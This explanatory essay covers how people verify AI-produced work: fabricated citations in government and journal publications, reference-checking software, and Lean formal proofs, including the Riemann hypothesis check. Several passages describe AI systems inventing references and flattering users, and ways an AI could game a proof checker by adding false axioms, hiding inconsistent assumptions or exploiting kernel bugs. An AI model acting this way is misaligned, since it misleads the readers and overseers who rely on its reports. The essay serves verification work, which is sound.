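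In its editors' note of 30 March, reproduced in Lee's *A clear violation*, the *Times* directed readers to the *Guardian* review and said it had found no issues in the reviewer's earlier pieces. It also stopped working with the reviewer, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. Fact-checking each sentence of the *Times* review might not have exposed the problem, since a copied description of a novel can be accurate. An editor would have had to compare the review with what others had already published.

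### When a government is the client or the author

In 2025, Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about an automated system for penalizing jobseekers. The report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed these errors. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed in the new version that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee.

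Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, counts refunds like Deloitte's among the costs that AI errors impose on people other than the developers. A refund can compensate the client for paying for unchecked work, and it gives consultants a financial reason to check. But members of parliament, journalists and jobseekers' advocates, as well as the department, could have read the report and relied on it, and they could not learn from the refund which passages were wrong.

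When a government writes a document itself, as South Africa did with its AI policy, it has no consultant's fee to recover. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) includes South Africa among governments embarrassed by AI fabrications. The people who need a correction include anyone who commented on the policy or planned to comply with it. They may be hard to identify, so a government has reason to announce the correction as prominently as it announced the policy.

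### What each remedy tells people

The remedies differ most in what they do for someone who has already read the false version.

| Remedy | Example | What an earlier reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent replacement | Judge Wingate's first replacement order | Nothing, without comparing the two versions |
| Withdrawal | KPMG's report | That something was wrong, but not which claims |
| Dated correction | The *Times* article on Canada | Which words were false |
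| Retraction | The PNAS commentary | That the whole piece is unreliable, and why |
| Partial refund | Deloitte's report | Nothing from the payment itself |
| Personal notice | *Disability Studies Quarterly* | What happened, without having to look for it |

All but the last of these methods depend on the reader returning to the publication or hearing about the correction. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* took the unusual step of contacting people directly. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an email the editor sent on 31 March to Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard. The editor apologized that an article in the journal had falsely cited her and five other scholars, and told her that the journal had retracted it.

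A false citation credits a scholar with something they did not write, perhaps in support of a view they reject. A scholar who knows about it can look for other copies of the reference and ask for corrections. Sending six emails takes little time. Writing to everyone who had cited the retracted article would take longer, but they are the most likely to have passed on its errors.

In a *Lancet* study summarized by 李 and 梅, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched about 120 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. When the study appeared in May 2026, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of those papers.

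Researchers disagree about how to handle a paper that contains a fabricated reference. Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued that such a paper should be retracted, because inventing references is misconduct and authors are responsible for it. Topaz and colleagues recommend prompt corrections or retractions when the fabricated references affect a paper's conclusions.

Bauchner's rule is easy to apply and would give authors a strong reason to check their references. But it would treat a fabricated source for a central finding the same as a garbled reference in the introduction to a sound clinical trial, and retracting the trial could deprive doctors of good evidence. A fabricated reference is always a reason to check every other reference in the paper, which the lawyers in *Lacey* failed to do with their brief. The editor can then choose the remedy based on how much of the argument still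 has support.

### What journals check automatically

Peer review is a poor safeguard against invented references. Each paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, has at least three reviewers. GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted for the 2025 conference and reported hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 of them, according to Fortune (2026). Reviewers mainly judge whether the methods and arguments are sound, and few have time to look up 50 references.

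Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they paste in ready-formatted reference entries without checking them.

Some journals now use software to check references. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals told the medical news site STAT that they already do this and had not found a fabricated reference in any paper they had published. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also said they had tools for verifying citations, while the publisher PLOS was still exploring how to add such checks. (李 and 梅 relay all four statements.) Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run the checks before peer review, so that reviewers don't spend hours on a paper with invented sources.

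These tools generally look for a record that matches the reference. Complete inventions are easy to catch this way, but many false references combine pieces of real ones. Joe Shockman, who runs the reference-checking company Grounded AI, calls these "Frankenstein" citations in a *Nature* passage reprinted by Longreads. In one example (Nature, 2026), Guillaume Cabanac found a reference to a paper he had supposedly published in *Nature*. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, and the digital identifier did not lead to it. Software that searched loosely for the title could have accepted this reference. Software that relied on the identifier would have flagged it, but would also flag a reference to a genuine paper if a model had given the wrong identifier.

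False alarms are a serious burden because invented references are still rare. GPTZero says that its own tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but has a higher rate of false alarms, since it flags anything it cannot find online. Suppose a journal's tool catches nearly every fabricated reference and wrongly flags just 1% of genuine ones. The papers in the *Lancet* study had about 48 references each on average, so if false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in a sound paper would be

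1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 38%

In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference. At these rates, only about one flagged paper in a hundred would contain one, so an editor shouldn't reject a paper because of a flag. It makes more sense to ask the author for a copy of the source, much as the Sixth Circuit ordered Steven Howe to produce the authorities cited in his brief. An author who has read the source can usually supply it in minutes.

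### Whether invented references are declining

The share of biomedical papers containing fabricated references rose fast between 2023 and early 2026. Topaz and colleagues found such references in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

A broader audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), examined 111 million references in papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and from three collections that consist largely of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. The *Lancet* study found far fewer in three years, but it covered different papers and counted only the cases it identified, rather than estimating a total. The audit also found that checks by preprint sites and journals catch only a fraction of these errors, and that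 the invented references disproportionately credit men and scholars who are already prominent.

Newer models seem to invent far fewer references. In tests reported by Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the 2024 model GPT-4o invented citations around 78–90% of the time, while OpenScholar, a system built for reviewing scientific literature, cited about as accurately as human experts. In November 2026, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More") described a Stanford study that tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 well-known quirks and weaknesses, using the prompts from the original papers. Nearly half of the weaknesses had practically vanished in the newer models, after about 16 months on average, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. A few weaknesses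 had grown worse, including flattering users. That month Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

This is good evidence that the models have improved, but it doesn't yet show a decline in false references in published papers. The *Lancet* figures end in February 2026, and papers appear months after their authors write them, so journals will probably keep publishing references from older models for some time. Some authors also still use older or cheaper models. The Stanford researchers reused published prompts that may be in newer models' training data, so ordinary requests could produce more errors. In the legal drafting tests by Liu and colleagues, the rate of false citations fell sharply and then rose again. Repeating the *Lancet* audit on papers from 2027 would resolve much of this uncertainty.

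Tay observes that almost all the invented references come from general-purpose chatbots that compose references without looking them up. A model that searches the web has real pages to cite but can still misdescribe them, so false claims can remain even if invented references disappear.

### Why a working reference may not support the claim

KPMG's report shows how little a correct reference may prove. GPTZero's investigators judged each of the 45 references twice. First they asked whether it accurately identified a real source. Then, for the 33 references with a likely match, they asked whether that source supported KPMG's claim. Combining their two lists gives this table:

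| How well the reference identified its source | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubtful, usually a wrong title (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Several details wrong or invented (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Too vague to trace (12) | not judged | not judged | not judged |

Only 1 of the 5 accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 6 of the 16 with the worst details. These numbers are too small to suggest that inaccurate references support claims better, but they are no evidence that an accurate reference means a sound claim. Some verdicts are also debatable. The investigators marked one source as only partly supporting its claim because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, and counted another as unsupportive because its footnote seemed to come two paragraphs too late.

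If KPMG had corrected every title, author and date that GPTZero could trace, it would have had 33 working references, and an automated check would probably have passed them all. But 14 of the sources would still not have supported the claims they were cited for, and another 7 would have supported them only in part. These 21 sources make up 64% of the corrected references.

Several of the failures are hard to spot without reading the source. The reference for UBS led to a real article about the bank's use of a Microsoft AI platform, but it did not describe agentic AI. A page about the Dutch telecom company KPN mentioned "agents", but they were human. KPMG claimed that the Austrian electricity company Verbund had AI agents that did real-time analysis, but the source was about Qurrent, a Swedish start-up in which Verbund's venture capital unit had invested. In another case the source was a railway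 company's 2019 press release, which did not mention AI.

Replacing a false reference with a real one can still leave the claim unsupported. Suppose the hospital manager from the opening example learns that Halvorsen and Pike's paper does not exist, searches for "nurses naps medication errors", and inserts the first real paper that comes up. The reference now leads to a real paper, but the 34% figure did not come from it, and the paper may have studied doctors or found no difference. The manager chose it because it resembled the claim, instead of basing the claim on what a paper found.

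Rudge drew a similar conclusion about Deloitte's revised report. He told the *Guardian* in October 2025 that several new references had sometimes replaced a single invented one, which suggested to him that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. Deloitte might reply that the claims were true and that it had now found evidence for them. A reader can test this only by looking for each claim in the new sources.

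In *The risk isn't AI*, a commentary on the *Times* and Deloitte cases, Hobson (2026) offers a checklist that covers both whether a text is factually correct and whether every link is "accurate and working". Software can help check the links in seconds, so a busy editor may be tempted to stop there. If a claim's reference fails, the editor should first treat the claim as unsupported and remove it. It can go back in once someone has read a real source and rewritten the claim to match, which may mean changing the number or leaving the sentence out.

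## Mathematicians checking AI-written proofs

Software can check whether a cited source exists, but a person still has to decide whether the source supports the claim. Software can check much more of a mathematical proof, because a proof is supposed to contain every step of its argument. If someone writes the proof in a precise enough language, a program can test every step without relying on the AI system that found it.

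That establishes whether the proof is correct. Anyone who wants to rely on the result, or announce it as a discovery, also has other questions to answer:

| | Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does every step follow? | A program, if the proof is in a formal language, or else expert readers |
| Fidelity | Does the proof answer the question people were asking? | Someone who knows the subject and reads the statement closely |
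| Novelty | Is this the first proof? | A search of the literature |
| Understanding | Can people explain why the result is true? | People who have worked through the argument |

### What Lean checks

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its creator, Leo de Moura, introduced it in 2013, and it is now the most popular system of its kind among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its users share a library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

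An author first writes the theorem in Lean's language, called the formal statement, and then a proof of it. Lean turns the proof into elementary steps and passes them to a small program called the kernel, which checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, so an AI system can't get past a gap by confidently claiming that a step is obvious.

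The kernel is small so that people need to trust only it, not the much larger software that produced the proof. It can still have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists fixes for three soundness issues, the kind of flaw that could let a false theorem through. Developers found them by using AI to attack the kernel. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a difficult proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent try this unless asked to.

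Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several checkers written by different people, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. These checkers are much more independent of one another than AI models from the same family, which often choose the same wrong answer. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound.

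Until recently, few mathematicians used Lean for new research because formalizing a proof took so long. Hales cites the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, whose proof took people about 20 work-years to formalize. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The kernel accepts whatever follows from the axioms, so people also need to check which axioms a proof uses. Lean has three standard ones, but authors can add more. An AI system that can't prove a theorem could declare it an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or contradictory axioms undermine every proof that depends on them. A single command lists all the axioms behind a theorem. It also exposes unfinished proofs, because authors type "sorry" in place of a missing step and Lean treats that as an axiom.

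Rute (2025), writing in Lean's discussion forum, accepts that a proof could legitimately use an extra axiom in place of an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thinks each added axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. In particular, 0 − 1 = 0. Now consider this equation:

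(*n* − 1) + 1 = *n*

The equation (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n* is always true in ordinary arithmetic. In Lean, it fails for the natural number *n* = 0, because Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0, which makes the left side 1 and the right side 0. The claim that it holds for every natural number is therefore false in Lean, and the kernel will reject any attempt to prove it. The author can fix the statement by requiring *n* to be at least 1, or by using integers, for which Lean gives 0 − 1 = −1.

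This mistake is fairly harmless because the author finds out that something is wrong. The convention is more dangerous when it makes a false claim true. No number satisfies *n* − 1 = *n* in ordinary arithmetic, but 0 does in Lean's natural numbers, so the kernel accepts a proof that such a number exists. A similar subtraction could go unnoticed in a long statement and make a hard problem trivial, and checking the proof would reveal no error.

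A proof can also pass Lean's check because the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. An example is the theorem "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square". There are no such primes, so the theorem is true only because it applies to no numbers. Lean can derive a contradiction from the assumption that a number is prime, even and greater than 2, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel would therefore also accept a proof that none of these numbers is a perfect square.

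Real examples can be harder to spot, since the assumptions may be spread over many definitions. Rute says that placing inconsistent assumptions before a theorem is a simple way to make an AI-written proof look believable when it isn't, though he had rarely seen such tricks. Listing the axioms does not reveal the inconsistency, because a theorem's own assumptions are not axioms. A better test is to ask for one example that satisfies all the assumptions. A theorem about even primes above 2 would fail this test because no such primes exist.

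Another test is to prove some easy cases. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems stated in Lean, recommends adding simpler variants with known answers. If someone can disprove a variant known to be true, a definition is probably wrong.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A short Lean version that uses natural numbers looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, since a false statement can be grammatical.

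An expert can spot this at a glance, but some statements take far more work to check. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably make the classification false, but the proof is weaker evidence than a careful reading of the definitions would be.

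Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the file proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw Lean code beside the paper could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the main result.

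The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if someone had designed them to mislead. In the strictest method, a person writes the formal statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called Comparator then builds the AI system's proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that statement, though the person still has to make sure the statement is correct.

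### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula closely connected with how prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

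There was no paper to read for the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, a referee would need almost 14 years to read that much.

The statement, however, takes up only a couple of lines. It concerns complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, like the two coordinates of a point on a map. Clause by clause, the version in Mathlib means:

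| Lean | In words | If someone left it out |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, | There would be no *s* to discuss |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at *s*, | The claim would cover every number and be false |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, | *s* = −2 would be a counterexample |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* is not 1, | The meaning would happen to stay the same |
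| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½. | There would be no conclusion |

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how the fourth clause came to be added. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one that depends on another convention, 1/0 = 0. David Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis lacked the clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the supplied value had been 0, then *s* = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false regardless of whether the hypothesis itself is true. The value is about −0.977, so the omission did no harm.

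Loeffler and Michael Stoll described this work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), the year before Alpöge's proof appeared. The timing is reassuring because it means neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed the question to fit the proof.

Buzzard's post had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, just eight days before the release. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, and answered each question:

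| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what the hypothesis says? | Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's version |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only the statement, and both found a match |
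| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including two with formal proofs of their own reliability |

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which contained no code that could interfere with them.

Some of this work started within hours of the announcement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the first day's results. The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the full proof after 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes.

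Sutherland also listed the runs that had problems. One checker reached its default time limit on five files, which passed when he raised the limit. An older version of con-leche declined the proof, without finding an error, because it did not support one of the constructions used. Sutherland published the files and instructions, so anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat his checks.

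Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* states the result in words: every zero of these functions with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis. The formal statements of the generalization came from the release, not Mathlib, so somebody had to read those too. The word "strictly" is essential, for example, because some *L*-functions have zeros with real part 0.

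Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked both results. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled and passed through Lean's kernel by 21 November. Nanoda then accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. Rubinstein also explained why the formal statements match what mathematicians mean by the two hypotheses.

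On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed it the next day. Six kernels accepted the shorter proof, and a check with Comparator showed that it proved the same five formal statements.

The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved. The checks covered every step, and nobody had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. The proof could be wrong only if several separately written checkers all missed the same error, or if number theorists misread a two-line statement they had studied beforehand.

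People who check a proof in ordinary language have no such program to run. Torres describes another attempt at the hypothesis, a 940-page draft by a human, Alessandro Masullo. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it on the day Alpöge released the Lean code. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems. In such cases, somebody has to establish whether each reported gap is real and whether the author can repair it, and experts may disagree.

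### Experts grading answers to Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent that writes proofs in ordinary language, on the 700 problems then marked "open" on the site. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes what happened when mathematicians checked the answers.

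Aletheia includes an AI verifier, which judged 212 of its answers potentially correct. Human mathematicians quickly filtered these down to 27, and specialists then examined the remaining ones in detail. The team could not give a definite grade to 12 of the 212, for example because the question was open-ended. The other 200 came out like this:

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
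| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The AI verifier left a residual error rate of 68.5%, or 93.5% if an answer to the wrong question counts as an error. Nobody graded the 488 answers it discarded, some of which may have been right, so its detection rate is unknown and 13 out of 700 can't be taken as Aletheia's success rate. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since December 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current model is wrong.

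Five mathematicians graded the first answer to problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth objected to a step that relied on "standard comparison theorems" without stating them. The graders still disagreed after discussing it, so the researchers used the answer from another run. In Lean, the author would have had to name the theorems and show that they applied, and the kernel's check would have resolved the disagreement.

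Checking the proofs in Lean would not have prevented the 50 correct answers to the wrong question. Aletheia often misread a technical term that has more than one accepted meaning, because nobody had given it the conventions listed on Bloom's site. Other questions were too easy because they contained a copying error or left out a condition. The site's wording of Problem 75 matched one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia solved it correctly, but outside experts found that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. A formal version of his statement would have had the same flaw, which only someone who knew what he was trying to ask could have noticed.

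### Solutions that were already in print

Nine of the 13 useful answers were not new. For five, Aletheia found a published solution. For another four, it produced its own solution, but people later found an earlier one. The remaining four answers seem new, though two solve only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of the project was searching the literature for earlier solutions and working out what each question meant.

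The team at one point counted nine new results, but the number fell as it searched further and consulted more experts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey published months later, still gives five new solutions and eight old ones, presumably from an earlier version of the study. A search cannot fully prove that a result is new, because an earlier solution may be hard for even specialists to find. Problem 1089, for example, follows from a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realized they had solved it.

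A formal proof does not show that a result is new. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean, together produced a formal solution to problem 397, which was thought to be open. The proof was correct and answered the question, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that essentially the same problem had appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

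Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training text without crediting the source. They checked Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had copied the four rediscovered solutions, but they could not rule out that it had learned the ideas in training. A mathematician who publishes such a proof as new may be taking credit for someone else's work.

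In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about, and the executive deleted the post. Feng and colleagues explain that "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched for a published solution and not found it. The executive had taken it to mean that nobody had solved the problem.

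The following month, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately described the achievement as finding published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. This was still useful, because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved. The solutions were still correct after OpenAI withdrew its claim, but a reader of the original announcement would have drawn a very different conclusion about what GPT-5 could do.

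### What people add to a correct proof

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, partly so that they can use the same ideas elsewhere. They have only begun to find out why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 further assumptions stated in classical terms. It does not yet prove any of these assumptions in full. The theorem is not in doubt, because the Lean proof covers everything, but number theorists cannot yet follow the whole argument in ordinary language.

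People have got further in checking an algorithm that Claude discovered for 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. For decades nobody had found a method with a smaller exponent, and many computer scientists assumed that none existed and used this assumption to argue that other problems must be hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that *n*^1.9992 steps are enough.

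For a list of a million numbers, this exponent would save only about 1% of the steps, even if the new method had no extra overhead. The result is valuable mainly for what people can learn from it about these problems, so the explanation matters a great deal.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that, after Claude found the algorithm, they worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it, derive further consequences and make the presentation accessible. They trace the method to a 1982 algorithm by Don Coppersmith for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The new algorithm needs only some entries of the resulting table, so it skips steps that contribute only to the other entries. They add that most known matrix methods would not work well here, and that they had tried similar ideas with other formulas and failed. They also use known links between problems to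 obtain faster methods for many other problems, including comparing tree-shaped data such as RNA structures.

Claude also verified the main results in Lean. Lean's kernel checks whether the proofs are valid, so it doesn't matter that the same AI system wrote both the original proofs and the Lean versions. In the CSIRO experiment, by contrast, a model's defense of its own answer was a poor check. The two authors take full responsibility for the paper.

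A simpler proof soon followed. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, accept a smaller speedup in exchange for a shorter argument. At its center is an identity that a reader can check with school algebra. Suppose the algorithm needs the table entry *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂. Set *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂. Then for any numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, adding up the bracket for *j* = 1, 2 and 3 gives

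Σ [(*x*₁ + *pⱼ*)(*yⱼ* + *qⱼ*) + (*x*₂ − *pⱼ*)*yⱼ*] − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃) = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂

Multiplying out the bracket gives (*x*₁ + *x*₂)*yⱼ* + *x*₁*qⱼ* + *pⱼqⱼ*. In the sum, the first terms cancel the product on the right of the minus sign, and the second terms vanish because the three *q*s add up to zero. The remaining terms add up to the entry.

This replaces two multiplications with seven, but the *x*s and *y*s can be anything, so Karingula and Lovett choose them to let many entries share the same products. Six of the seven products can each be used for *k* different entries, where *k* is a number they choose, so the algorithm needs an average of only 6/*k* shared products per entry. It repeats this process on smaller and smaller blocks of the table. The kernel could confirm the identity without showing a reader that sharing is why it helps.

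Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simpler arguments, then refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They say they directed the investigation, critically evaluated the AI systems' proposals, and developed the final argument, for which they take responsibility.

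## AI laboratories checking security findings and research results

AI laboratories also announce discoveries in computer security and AI research, but few come with a proof that a program can check step by step. Some can be tested nearly as decisively, while others can only be judged by experts, who often disagree.

### Where the seeds came from

NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of elliptic curves in 2000. These are mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages so recipients can check who sent them. Most of the curves came with a seed, an arbitrary-looking number. A fixed formula scrambles the seed, and the result determines one of the numbers that define the curve.

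Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where it got them. Someone who secretly knew how to break a few rare curves could have tried different seeds until one produced a breakable curve. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out that people had reason to be suspicious, because the NSA put a backdoor in a different standard, a random number generator.

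The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the wording. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found a different answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock. Its numbers look random, but the same starting number always gives the same sequence.

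Anyone can therefore test the claim. For P-256, one of the curves that secure much of the web, the recipe is:

1. Take 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, which a computer stores as 871696354, the number of seconds since the start of 1970.
2. Start drand48 from that number and cut its output into pieces of 20 bytes.
3. Try each piece as a seed, and discard those that don't give a valid curve.
4. Compare the 1,842nd piece with the seed that NIST published.

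They match. A nearly right recipe would give a completely different number, so a judge can't give credit for a near miss. Luck can't explain the match either. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and trying 7,000 pieces from each second would give roughly 2³⁹ candidates. With 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, the chance that any candidate matches a particular published seed by accident is about 1 in 2¹²¹.

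*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, checked the answer to a question for which he had offered a reward in 2023: where the seeds came from. He wrote his own version of the program and lists ten published seeds that the method produces from six clock times. His check did not depend on Claude's reasoning, the numbers he compared had been in print for 26 years, and he could have refused to pay the reward.

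The match proves how the NSA generated the seeds, but it doesn't quite prove that nobody chose among them. The same six clock times also produce 11 valid seeds that NIST never published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for their omission. A bug in the 1997 software is one possibility.

He therefore calculated how many options the NSA could have had. If it could pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds from each, it had about a billion options (2³⁰). The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a hypothetical attack that would have used 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many. The discovery rules out that attack, which few specialists had considered a serious danger.

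### Reports of software flaws

A person or an AI system that reports a flaw in a program can often supply a similar test, in the form of an input that makes the program misbehave. A report normally goes through these steps:

1. The finder tells the program's maintainers privately, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw first.
2. A maintainer runs the input on a clean copy of the program to see whether the problem appears.
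3. Someone judges how severe the flaw is, meaning what an attacker could do with it.
4. The maintainers fix the code and run the input again.
5. They publish the flaw and tell users to update.

The second step has a fairly clear result, but the third requires judgment, because a crash may give an attacker control of a computer or may only be a nuisance.

Maintainers have trouble when reports arrive without a working test. The curl project, whose free software transfers data over the internet on billions of devices, used to pay for reports of genuine vulnerabilities. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments at the end of January 2026 after the project received a large number of poor reports, many of them AI-generated. By his account, the share of reports that were genuine fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. He had earlier estimated that each report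 occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours.

The time needed to find one genuine flaw this way is the time spent checking a report divided by the share of reports that are genuine. If three people each spend an hour on a report, finding one genuine flaw takes 20 hours of work when 15% of reports are genuine, and 60 hours when 5% are. A small team, partly made up of volunteers, did this work. The senders lost almost nothing by being wrong and might have earned a reward.

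AI tools were only part of the problem, since Stenberg also credited an AI-assisted list of possible defects with leading to about 50 fixes in 2025. The list came from a researcher who had sorted through the results before sending them.

Anthropic's work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went much better. Over two weeks in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched thousands of Firefox's code files for flaws. Anthropic's staff reproduced the first flaw it found on a separate machine, had two colleagues confirm it, and sent it to Mozilla with a proposed fix. Mozilla then invited them to send the rest in bulk without checking each one.

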